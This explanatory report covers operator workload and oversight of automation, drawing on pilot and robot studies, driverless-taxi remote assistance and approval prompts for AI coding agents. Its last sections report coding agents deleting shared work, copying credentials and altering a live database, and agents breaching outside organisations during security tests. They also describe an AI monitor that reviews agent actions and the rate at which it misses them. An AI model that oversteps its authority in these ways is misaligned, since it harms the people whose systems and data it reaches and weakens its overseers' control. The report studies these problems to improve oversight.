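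Vogl and colleagues' experiment gave a different result. Twenty-four Army aviators watched warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel, all at the same time. When the task model's estimate passed an upper limit, the software either took over a subtask or suggested that the pilot hand it over. Below a lower limit, it returned a subtask or suggested taking one back. When the software did the switching, the pilot could not override it. Each pilot used both methods, with and without a panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits. The averages across the two displays were:

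| Average | Software switches | Software suggests, pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 61.6 | 60.8 |
| Workload rating during the task (1–10) | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Workload according to the task model | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| Score for understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Score on the radio task (0–100) | 44 | 69 |

According to the task model, pilots had more to do when they made the decision themselves. However, they did not rate the work as harder, and they understood the situation much better. The questions used to test their understanding may partly explain this advantage. One example was which tasks had run automatically in the previous round, which is easier to remember for someone who had to decide. Every version used automation, so the experiment does not show how much either method reduced workload compared with no automation.

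Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend hiding it by default. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the average scores, which were nearly the same with and without the panel on the NASA-TLX and better with it on the researchers' measure of multitasking. Designers therefore have reason to be cautious about the recommendation.

Automation can also respond to things other than workload, such as how close the operator is. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm. For six, the robot slowed down as they came closer. Another 11 could choose its speed with buttons, and ten worked with a fixed speed. People with buttons reported the most freedom to decide, but also higher demands than those with the fixed speed. They pressed the buttons only about once on average. Assembly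 times were shortest with the robot that adjusted its own speed, partly because it could run at full speed when nobody was near, while the fixed-speed robot always ran at 65 per cent.

A system that adapts to a person's state may also take effort to get used to. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes three groups of people who operated two robot arms remotely with assistance. For one group, the assistance depended on their emotional state. That group gave the highest average ratings of mental workload in the first two tasks, at 6.2 and 8.0. However, they reported less negative feeling than one of the other groups in the first task, and the assistance did not reduce their sense of control. Adaptation may therefore make work more pleasant without making it less demanding.

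Reviews are more favourable to adaptive automation in general, but they do not settle whether the operator or the machine should adjust the automation. Jessica Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis of studies published since 2000, *Teaming with Technology*, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed comparisons with adaptable automation, which the operator adjusts, and found conflicting results. One study reported lower workload and better awareness when people controlled the automation, but better overall performance when the machine did. Another reported that adaptive automation reduced workload more.

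### Automatic switching or the operator's choice

The argument that overloaded people cannot delegate has some support. Saghafian and colleagues report that operators tend to use automation sparingly, and may realise too late that they need it or be too busy to choose a suitable level.

The operator may still know things that the detector does not measure. A busy operator may be about to finish, or may be working hard on one robot because its situation is unusual. If the machine takes over then, the operator has to work out what has changed as well as deal with the original problem. Handing work back can also surprise the operator, especially if their load has fallen only because they are waiting for a phone call.

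Physiological triggers also raise a privacy problem. Heart or brain signals may show that someone is ill, tired or struggling, and an employer could use them to judge staff. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a system that responds to frustration might have to qualify for that exception. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that laboratory methods with more than 90 per cent accuracy depend on body-worn sensors and eye trackers, whereas researchers have estimated drivers' workload from traffic and road conditions alone.

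Operators can combine the two approaches by deciding in advance what should happen when they are overloaded. At the plant, they could agree that whenever three or more robots need help at once, any robot with a blocked route takes the longer mapped one without the operator's approval. In the earlier calculation for five robots without route approvals, this rule would apply about 14 per cent of the time. The software can count the robots exactly and needs no physiological data. The count does not measure the operator's strain, but a mistaken switch only makes a robot drive farther, and a message on the screen can show that the rule is active.

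When a change is harder to reverse, the software can suggest it and leave the decision to the operator, as in the version of the Army experiment that gave pilots the better understanding. Some decisions should not depend on workload. The design pattern by van Tuijn and colleagues lets the designer lock critical tasks to human approval before a mission, so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during it. At the plant, opening a valve would be one of those tasks.

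## Testing whether workload fell and the operator can still take over

An operator may report a low workload because the machine rarely needs help, or because they have stopped checking it. A designer who has removed approvals or delegated work to the machine therefore has to test both whether the operator's workload fell and whether the operator can still step in when the machine fails.

### What a low workload score can hide

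Reducing operators' workload can also reduce their reason to follow events. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* cites an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which either the operator or the software chose an agent's path. People performed better when the software chose, but their situation awareness was significantly lower. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they released the weapon than they did under full automation.

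Operators' awareness also depends on how they use the time they gain. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who turn to other tasks while using these systems are less aware than when they drive manually. An operator at the chemical plant who uses quiet minutes to study the robots' map may know more than before, while one who does paperwork may know less, even though both could report the same low workload.

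Having too little to do is also a problem. *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* (2022), a review, warns that a person monitoring an uncrewed ship through long, uneventful stretches of open water may become bored and passive, and would then need time to understand the situation in an emergency. The review bases this prediction largely on evidence from other vehicles, including reports of increased boredom among operators of uncrewed aircraft.

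After their assembly experiment, Sellner and colleagues noted that the NASA-TLX questionnaire doesn't capture boredom or frequent interruptions well. An operator whom the robots seldom called might enjoy the rest or resent being on call for nothing. A separate question about boredom would help distinguish these reactions.

Operators can also lose track of events while they are busy. The review of uncrewed ships describes an airliner that struck a seawall at Boston's Logan airport in 1973. The crew had been trying to interpret their automated flight director, a display that guides the pilots, and paid too little attention to height, heading and speed.

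Workload may also be a poor predictor of how well someone takes over. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) found no effect of workload on performance after a failure. People did worse when their trust in the automation rose above their own average, but only if they had average or high trust to begin with.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An operator who no longer drives robots by hand may drive them as well as ever a week after training but much more slowly six months later. The plant could time each operator reversing a robot out of a narrow passage before the change, and again after three and six months.

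### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The main evidence on this question is Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of each system by degree of automation. A version ranks higher if the machine does more of a given function, or if it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare the expected effect of automation to felling trees, which fall harder the taller they are. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make performance worse when it fails.

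The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means it did not consistently rise or fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a secondary task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
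| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

The averages are all in the expected direction, but tau measures only how consistent an effect is, not whether people took one second or one minute longer to recover.

The evidence on workload is the weakest. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four. The meta-analysis reports a p-value of 0.056 for the average relationship, but its test statistic (t = −1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies of partly automated cars found unsuitable levels of workload, while others found levels similar to those in manual driving.

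Automation can reduce an operator's workload and awareness at the same time. Li, Wickens and colleagues studied people controlling a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. The meta-analysis included unpublished results from the same four researchers, in which more automation consistently improved routine performance and lowered both workload and awareness. The automation would have looked successful in a test that measured only routine performance and workload.

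The meta-analysis also suggests that the risk increases most when automation goes from only analysing information to also helping to choose actions. Six experiments compared these two kinds of automation, and the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the same research group, so the advice is plausible but has less evidence behind it than the figure suggests.

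### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four show little sign of the predicted effects. Results from a few hours in a laboratory may therefore not apply to experienced operators. But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation broke down, and it found no effect, so there was very little evidence either way about experts and automation failures.

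*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator as they carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues object that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve did not close, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and more help from working software could well make a valve fault easier to handle. At the chemical plant, the equivalent would be a robot that correctly finds a stuck valve. To test what happens when operators rely on a machine that has failed, the robot would have to wrongly report the valve as closed.

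They also question the awareness measure, which was based on how important crews said various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of touch with the process.

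In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer these criticisms and keep their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators was an obvious weakness of the meta-analysis, and they leave open whether its findings apply to complex workplaces.

A later experiment supports the original claim, though again in a simplified task. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people used software that helped detect conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to deal with a conflict, people with the lower degree of automation resolved it faster.

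Slower recovery is a risk for designers to test, even though nobody can say how large it will be. The plant's operators know their robots better than students know a laboratory task, but they may also trust the robots more, so the plant cannot work out the size of the risk from published averages.

### Helping operators catch up

An operator who has lost track of events can still take over if the screen helps them catch up quickly. Sellner and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 32 people. When a robot requested help, the software replayed the last few seconds of the robot's activity, and people had to identify which of seven errors had occurred.

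The replay lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or was just a still picture. The researchers combined these four lengths with four displays:

- video from the robot that carried the cameras;
- the same video with a simplified drawing of the beam and connector;
- the same video with two other camera views;
- all of these together.

Each person tried four of the 16 combinations, six times each, which gave 48 answers for each combination. Between trials, they played a video game so that they weren't watching the robots.

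People answered fastest after 5 or 10 seconds of replay. They took longer with a still picture, presumably because they had to work out how the robot had got there. They were most accurate after 20 seconds of replay. Extra camera views also improved accuracy but slowed people down, while the simplified drawing added no significant delay.

The advantage of short replays may come partly from how the researchers measured time. The clock started when the replay began, and nobody could answer until it ended, so every answer after a 20-second replay took at least 20 seconds, though some people may have known the answer sooner. In a control room, operators should be able to stop the replay as soon as they understand the problem.

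The experiment also did not count the time needed to correct the fault. Suppose that operators at the plant take 20 seconds to diagnose a stopped robot after a short replay and are right 70 per cent of the time. With a long replay they take 32 seconds and are right 85 per cent of the time. If a wrong diagnosis wastes two minutes, the expected times are:

short replay: 20 + 0.30 × 120 = 56 seconds

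long replay: 32 + 0.15 × 120 = 50 seconds

The long replay is better whenever a wrong diagnosis wastes more than 80 seconds. If a robot may be leaking battery fluid, the plant might instead want the operator to stop everything immediately and diagnose the fault later.

A replay helps only after someone has noticed the problem. Every trial began with a request from the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would notice a fault the robot missed.

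### A test procedure

Suppose the plant wants to know whether it can safely stop asking operators to approve routes along mapped corridors. It could compare the two arrangements as follows:

1. **Set the pass marks first.** The plant decides how quickly an operator must stop a faulty robot and how many missed faults it will accept. If it waits for the results, a large drop in workload may tempt it to excuse slow recoveries.
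2. **Choose the people who will do the job.** They should include new and slower operators, and nobody who designed the system.
3. **Train to a fixed standard.** Everyone practises both arrangements until they can complete three rounds in a row without a serious error and their times have stopped improving. A fixed number of hours would leave some people still learning during the test.
4. **Balance the order.** Half of the operators start with approvals and half without, so that practice and tiredness affect both arrangements about equally.
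5. **Add a secondary task.** Operators might log radio calls, with the same number of calls and the same instructions about priority in both arrangements.
6. **Run full shifts.** A 15-minute trial gives people little time to become bored.
7. **Degrade one robot without warning.** Operators know that a fault may occur at some point, but not when or what kind. A colleague beside the robot can stop it if the operator does not.
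8. **Record more than the questionnaire.** The software logs how busy the operator is, how long robots stand idle, when the fault begins, when the operator first reacts and when the robot is safe. It also logs wrong actions, such as stopping a healthy robot.

Balancing takes more care with several arrangements. With four of them, A to D, a quarter of the operators could follow each of these orders:

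| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the different orders, each arrangement comes once in every position and directly follows each of the others once, so tiredness from one arrangement doesn't always affect the same other one.

The choice of fault matters as much as the order. If the robot sets off an alarm when it fails, the test measures only how well people respond to an alarm. A fault that is harder to notice would be a slow drift in the robot's position estimate, so the map shows it in one corridor while its camera shows another. The plant should test both kinds, since an operator could handle one well and miss the other.

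The fault should come after a long period of reliable work, because operators are less likely to notice problems with a very reliable machine. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the "automation conundrum". A test with a fault every ten minutes keeps operators more alert than they would be in real work.

To measure an operator's awareness, the software can occasionally hide the display and ask where a certain robot is, what it is doing and where it will go next. The questions must be about current events, because an operator could rely on training alone to answer questions about how the robots normally work. These questions can prompt people to watch more closely, so the plant should avoid asking them shortly before a fault.

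### Judging a mixed result

Suppose 24 operators each work one shift under each arrangement, and a robot's position estimate drifts once per shift. The results below are invented, with the operator's busy time and the robots' lost time taken from the earlier queue calculation for five robots.

| Result | With route approvals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 52 | 38 |
| Time the operator is busy with the robots | 89% | 64% |
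| Time each robot spends not working | 47% | 23% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 81% | 64% |
| Median time to stop the faulty robot | 35 s | 62 s |
| Operators who stopped a healthy robot first | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Faults noticed within two minutes | 23 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| – if it was the operator's first fault | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| – if it was the operator's second fault | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

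The median includes missed faults as times of more than two minutes. Leaving them out would make the arrangement without approvals look better than it was.

Workload clearly fell and the robots got more done, but recovery became slower and less reliable. The last two rows explain much of the difference, because operators who had already met one fault noticed the next almost equally well under both arrangements. Real faults are rare, so the result for the first fault is probably the better guide to what would happen at work.

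The plant can then compare the gain with the added risk. Without approvals, about 1.2 more robots are working at any moment, which adds roughly 9.4 robot-hours in an eight-hour shift. Suppose a position estimate drifts like this once in 60 shifts, and operators miss an additional third of these faults, as they did the first time. Over 180 shifts, the plant would gain about 1,700 robot-hours of work, and operators would miss one more fault.

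A lighter workload for the operator is worth a missed fault if the fault leaves a robot stuck in the wrong corridor for an afternoon, but no reduction in workload is worth it if the robot could hit a maintenance worker. Averaging all the results or giving a single overall score would hide this difference.

The numbers are also uncertain. If the two arrangements were equally safe, a gap as large as 12 of 12 against 8 of 12 would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Even the perfect record with approvals is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22 per cent. Small tests can reveal a large problem, but ruling out a rare one takes many more trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than one fault in 20, the plant would need 59 first faults in a row without a miss.

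The plant could remedy this without bringing back every approval. The software could compare the camera image with the map and sound an alarm if they don't match. Operators could also check each robot's position every ten minutes. At five seconds per robot, this would take about 4 per cent of their time, far less than the approvals did. The plant should then repeat the test with new operators, because the original 24 would now expect the position to drift.

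### Flaws in published tests

Many experiments on adjustable autonomy would not pass such a test. Some have so few participants that one unusually good or bad operator can decide the result. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, for example, three people used each display. Others rely on experts who helped build the system and so know which faults to expect, as in Sellner and colleagues' assembly experiment and the DARPA exercise.

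Practice can make the last arrangement tested look better, as may have happened in Chiou and colleagues' simulated maze. Randomizing the order solves this only if people have had similar amounts of training in each arrangement. For example, an operator who has approved routes for five years but let robots choose them for only one afternoon can't judge either arrangement fairly.

Questionnaires alone can mislead even in a well-balanced experiment. For trials where operators had another task alongside the robots, Sellner and colleagues report only NASA-TLX scores for workload. They don't report how much of the other task the operators got done, which matters to an employer who wants to give operators a second job.

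The most serious omission from a test is an unexpected failure. Bray-Miners and colleagues found that research on uncrewed vehicles most often measures situation awareness, workload and task performance. An experiment can measure all three without ever requiring the operator to take over. If the machine works throughout, the arrangement that gives the operator the least to do will usually look best.

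## Watching the load on operators in deployed systems

Even a careful test covers only a few shifts and the faults its designers thought of. In daily use, many machines may need help at the same moment, and operators may gradually stop reading what they approve. Driverless taxis and AI coding agents provide evidence of both problems, although much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

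### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi can ask a remote assistant for help when it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they run remote assistance. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all answered by letter.

Motional's letter describes a typical case. The vehicle stops and proposes a plan to the assistant, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre only if its own sensors show that the way is clear.

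| Company | What remote staff may do | How the company checks their work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Reviews recorded sessions |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Searches its log of interactions; managers watch shifts live |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | Measures the time to connect and to resolve a request |
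| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Monitors and audits interactions |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Audits a sample of requests |
| Waymo | Give advice | Measures correctness and handling time |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Tracks how busy staff are in real time |

Only Tesla lets its remote staff drive the cars. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

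An assistant's bad advice can still do harm, even though the companies say that their vehicles reject unsafe suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The report does not describe how busy the assistant was, so the case is not evidence about workload.

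The senator's office also compared network delays, which averaged between about 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. A delay of 300 milliseconds may make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a maximum delay for remote advice. Network delay is only a small part of the wait for advice. Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", and the assistant presumably spends most of that time looking at the scene and answering.

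### Vehicles per assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. This is far more than the five vehicles per person that worked well in the Coventry experiment, but those participants had to watch their vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants answer a request, return to a pool and take the next request from any vehicle in the fleet.

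The ratio of vehicles to assistants is a poor measure of how busy the assistants are. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, some of which will be parked or charging. The 70 assistants include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, and each assistant is allowed to answer only the kinds of request they have qualified for. Above all, the ratio leaves out how often the vehicles request help and how long each answer takes.

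Waymo's mileage shows how much this matters. Its vehicles drive about 4 million miles a week, which is 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. If a request takes 20 seconds to handle, the assistants' average load would be:

| Vehicles ask once every | Requests per assistant per hour | Assistant busy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 miles | 13 | 7% |
| 2.7 miles | 126 | 70% |
| 1 mile | 340 | 189%, so requests pile up |

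All three cases have 43 vehicles per assistant. The 20-second interaction time is an assumption, because Waymo says only that an interaction typically lasts seconds. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which row is closest to reality, since all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help.

In its letter, Waymo calls the request rate a trade secret and says the raw number is not material. The company also says that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies. But such a request can still take up an assistant's time if the assistant has already started to look at it. A large share of these requests could mean either that the cars send requests early as a precaution or that replies come too late to be useful.

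Motional reports that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. The company attributes the change to better lane-changing and avoidance. These are shares of all interactions, so the total could have risen or fallen. It would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if the number of other interactions had stayed constant, or risen fifteenfold if the number about obstacles had.

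### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. These requests backed up, and in some cases slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

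The city's account is more serious. According to a summary of a March 2026 public hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff and emergency services also had trouble reaching the company, which in one case took almost an hour to respond. Some of the extra work therefore fell on people who were not Waymo's operators.

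These figures do not show how many of the 1,500 cars stopped because they were waiting for an assistant. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. But it told the hearing that a surge in requests had slowed both its assistants and its hotline for emergency services.

An average request rate would not have predicted the backlog, because the cars all needed help for the same reason. Suppose 1,500 cars are driving through a power cut with 70 assistants on duty. Each car asks for confirmation after every two minutes of driving, and each answer takes 20 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 3.5 requests a second, so each car gets an answer only once every 429 seconds. It drives for 120 of those seconds, waits for 289 (nearly five minutes) and spends 20 with the assistant. Even if the requests were evenly spaced, avoiding the waits would take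 more than 200 assistants.

The real delays may have been longer than such a calculation suggests, because stopped cars get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, cites pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Assistants may need to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Missy Cummings, who ran the earlier drone experiment with Mitchell, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

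Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The company is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should prevent a repeat of the surge, but a flood or a network failure could cause another, so the company still needs a plan for when its staff receive more requests than they can answer.

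### Approval prompts in AI coding agents

With coding agents, the problem develops more slowly. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, as noted earlier, but Anthropic also reports that they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they do not approve everything. The difference does not prove that users read prompts less carefully than plans, because a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command does.

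Many users had already cut down on prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some 62 per cent had at some point turned prompts off or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

Two reports quantify the earlier finding that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises as they use it more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's study, reports that new users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

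Both changes make sense if experienced users watch the agent and step in only when something looks wrong. New users who approve each action individually have less need to interrupt because they can refuse. Anthropic thinks growing trust is one likely cause, but notes that some users may only be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who dislike the tool may also give up early, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed. The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions those users failed to notice.

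### How a check becomes a habit

A user who has approved 50 harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too. The approval prompt interrupts work they want to finish, and they can clear it with one keypress. Reading every command carefully takes time and almost never changes their decision.

The prompt may also give the user too little information. For example, it may show a short command that runs a long script without showing what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. The reports cannot show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions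 of each kind ended without damage.

To test users' attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repetition turns checking into a habit but does not prove it, because Anthropic does not report assigning testers at random to see the command early or late. Those who had already answered many prompts may have been faster or less careful workers to begin with.

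Repetition during the session also cannot explain most of the misses, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought the habit from their own work or not recognised the danger. Developers might also take more care with their own files than the testers took with someone else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them.

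*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that most of them considered supervising agents demanding, even when their workload had fallen. The study hypothesizes that this effort leads them to approve code they do not fully understand. It also suggests that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt it may check its approval requests less closely. There is no evidence yet for either hypothesis, but the study's advice to count supervision as part of the work applies whichever is right.

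If the low catch rate held in normal use, prompts would take a lot of users' time for each dangerous command caught. If one prompt in 2,000 were dangerous and each prompt took ten seconds, users would spend 5.6 hours on prompts for every dangerous command they saw, and about 41 hours for every one they caught.

### What can replace a prompt for every action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval. Some, such as Devin, present a plan for approval and later ask the user to review the finished code. Others, including OpenAI's Codex, let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when it needs something outside. Users can also write standing rules about which actions need permission.

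Claude Code's current default, called auto mode, uses software to check most of the riskier actions. The agent can read files without a check, and it can edit files in the user's project without one because the user can inspect and undo those changes. A separate AI model reviews other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the user.

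In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring the user's approval as well would therefore have interrupted people constantly and raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point.

The automatic check did less well on real cases. Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. On ordinary work, it wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of actions.

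Anthropic also compared real sessions, but only those that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

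All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the product, and they compare the automatic check with people who mostly approve without looking. Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems and says the check is no substitute for it.

### When agents exceed their authority

The case for fewer prompts depends on what an agent might do without them. Anthropic's internal records include incidents in which agents deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login credential to another system and tried to change a live database. The company attributes these incidents to agents trying too hard to finish a task.

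More serious incidents followed in 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

These incidents show that a developer cannot rely on an agent to stay within its instructions, although they happened in security tests rather than ordinary coding sessions and do not show whether approval prompts would have stopped the agents. If users see fewer prompts, something else has to limit what the agent can reach. The developer also has to check that this limit works, since the OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated.

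One option is to require more than a routine approval for certain actions. In auto mode, for example, a user who wants to send confidential data outside the company has to leave the mode or run the command personally. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends confirming the goal and scope before work starts, and keeping checkpoints so that users can undo damage. Checkpoints can restore deleted files but cannot retrieve data that has already left the company.

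Users should also be able to choose between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends. Otherwise an agent may ask for permission to do the same thing in a slightly different way, which adds prompts and gives a tired user another chance to approve it.

### What to monitor

The operating team can record six indicators from the first day and compare each with its normal value.

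| Indicator | What to record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | The number for each machine, with the cause | The rate jumps after an update, or one cause accounts for a growing share |
| Simultaneous requests | The largest number of machines waiting at once in each hour | The peak rises although the hourly total does not |
| Waiting time | Every wait, including for requests that nobody answered or the machine withdrew | The longest waits grow while the average stays about the same |
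| Approval time | The time from opening a request to answering it | Operators answer faster than anyone could read the request |
| Overrides | How often operators refuse or reverse a machine's choice, and how often it rejects their advice | Refusals almost stop, although audits still find bad decisions |
| Missed faults | Faults that came to light only through an audit, a planted test or later damage | The number rises, or operators miss several of the same kind |

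The chemical plant can use the earlier queue calculation as a baseline. With five robots and no route approvals, the plant should expect about 154 requests an hour and an average wait of 12 seconds, with three or more robots needing the operator at once 14 per cent of the time. If the hourly total matches but three or more robots need help at once far more often, the requests probably have a common cause, such as a weak radio signal in one building.

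An average can hide long waits. In the earlier example of a network failure, the last of the five robots waited eight minutes. If such a failure happened once in an hour and the other 149 requests still waited 12 seconds on average, the hour's average would rise only to about 19 seconds. The plant should therefore look at the longest waits as well.

Short approval times are hard to interpret because an expert may recognise a familiar request at a glance. But if an operator takes one second to approve either a routine photograph or the opening of a valve, the plant has reason to look more closely. It should first check whether the requests are clear and whether there are too many. If it simply tells operators to take longer, they may learn to wait before pressing the same button.

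Missed faults are the hardest to count because nobody noticed them at the time. The plant can have someone review a random sample of approved requests, including those that caused no trouble. It can also insert an occasional false request, as Anthropic did, provided approving it has no effect and operators know such tests take place. As with the earlier test of missed faults, operators could catch every one of a few false requests and still have a fairly high miss rate.

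Each warning sign also needs a planned response. Zoox says it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, brings in more staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of available taxis. A plant with one operator has fewer options, but robots it does not urgently need can finish their current task and park until the queue clears.
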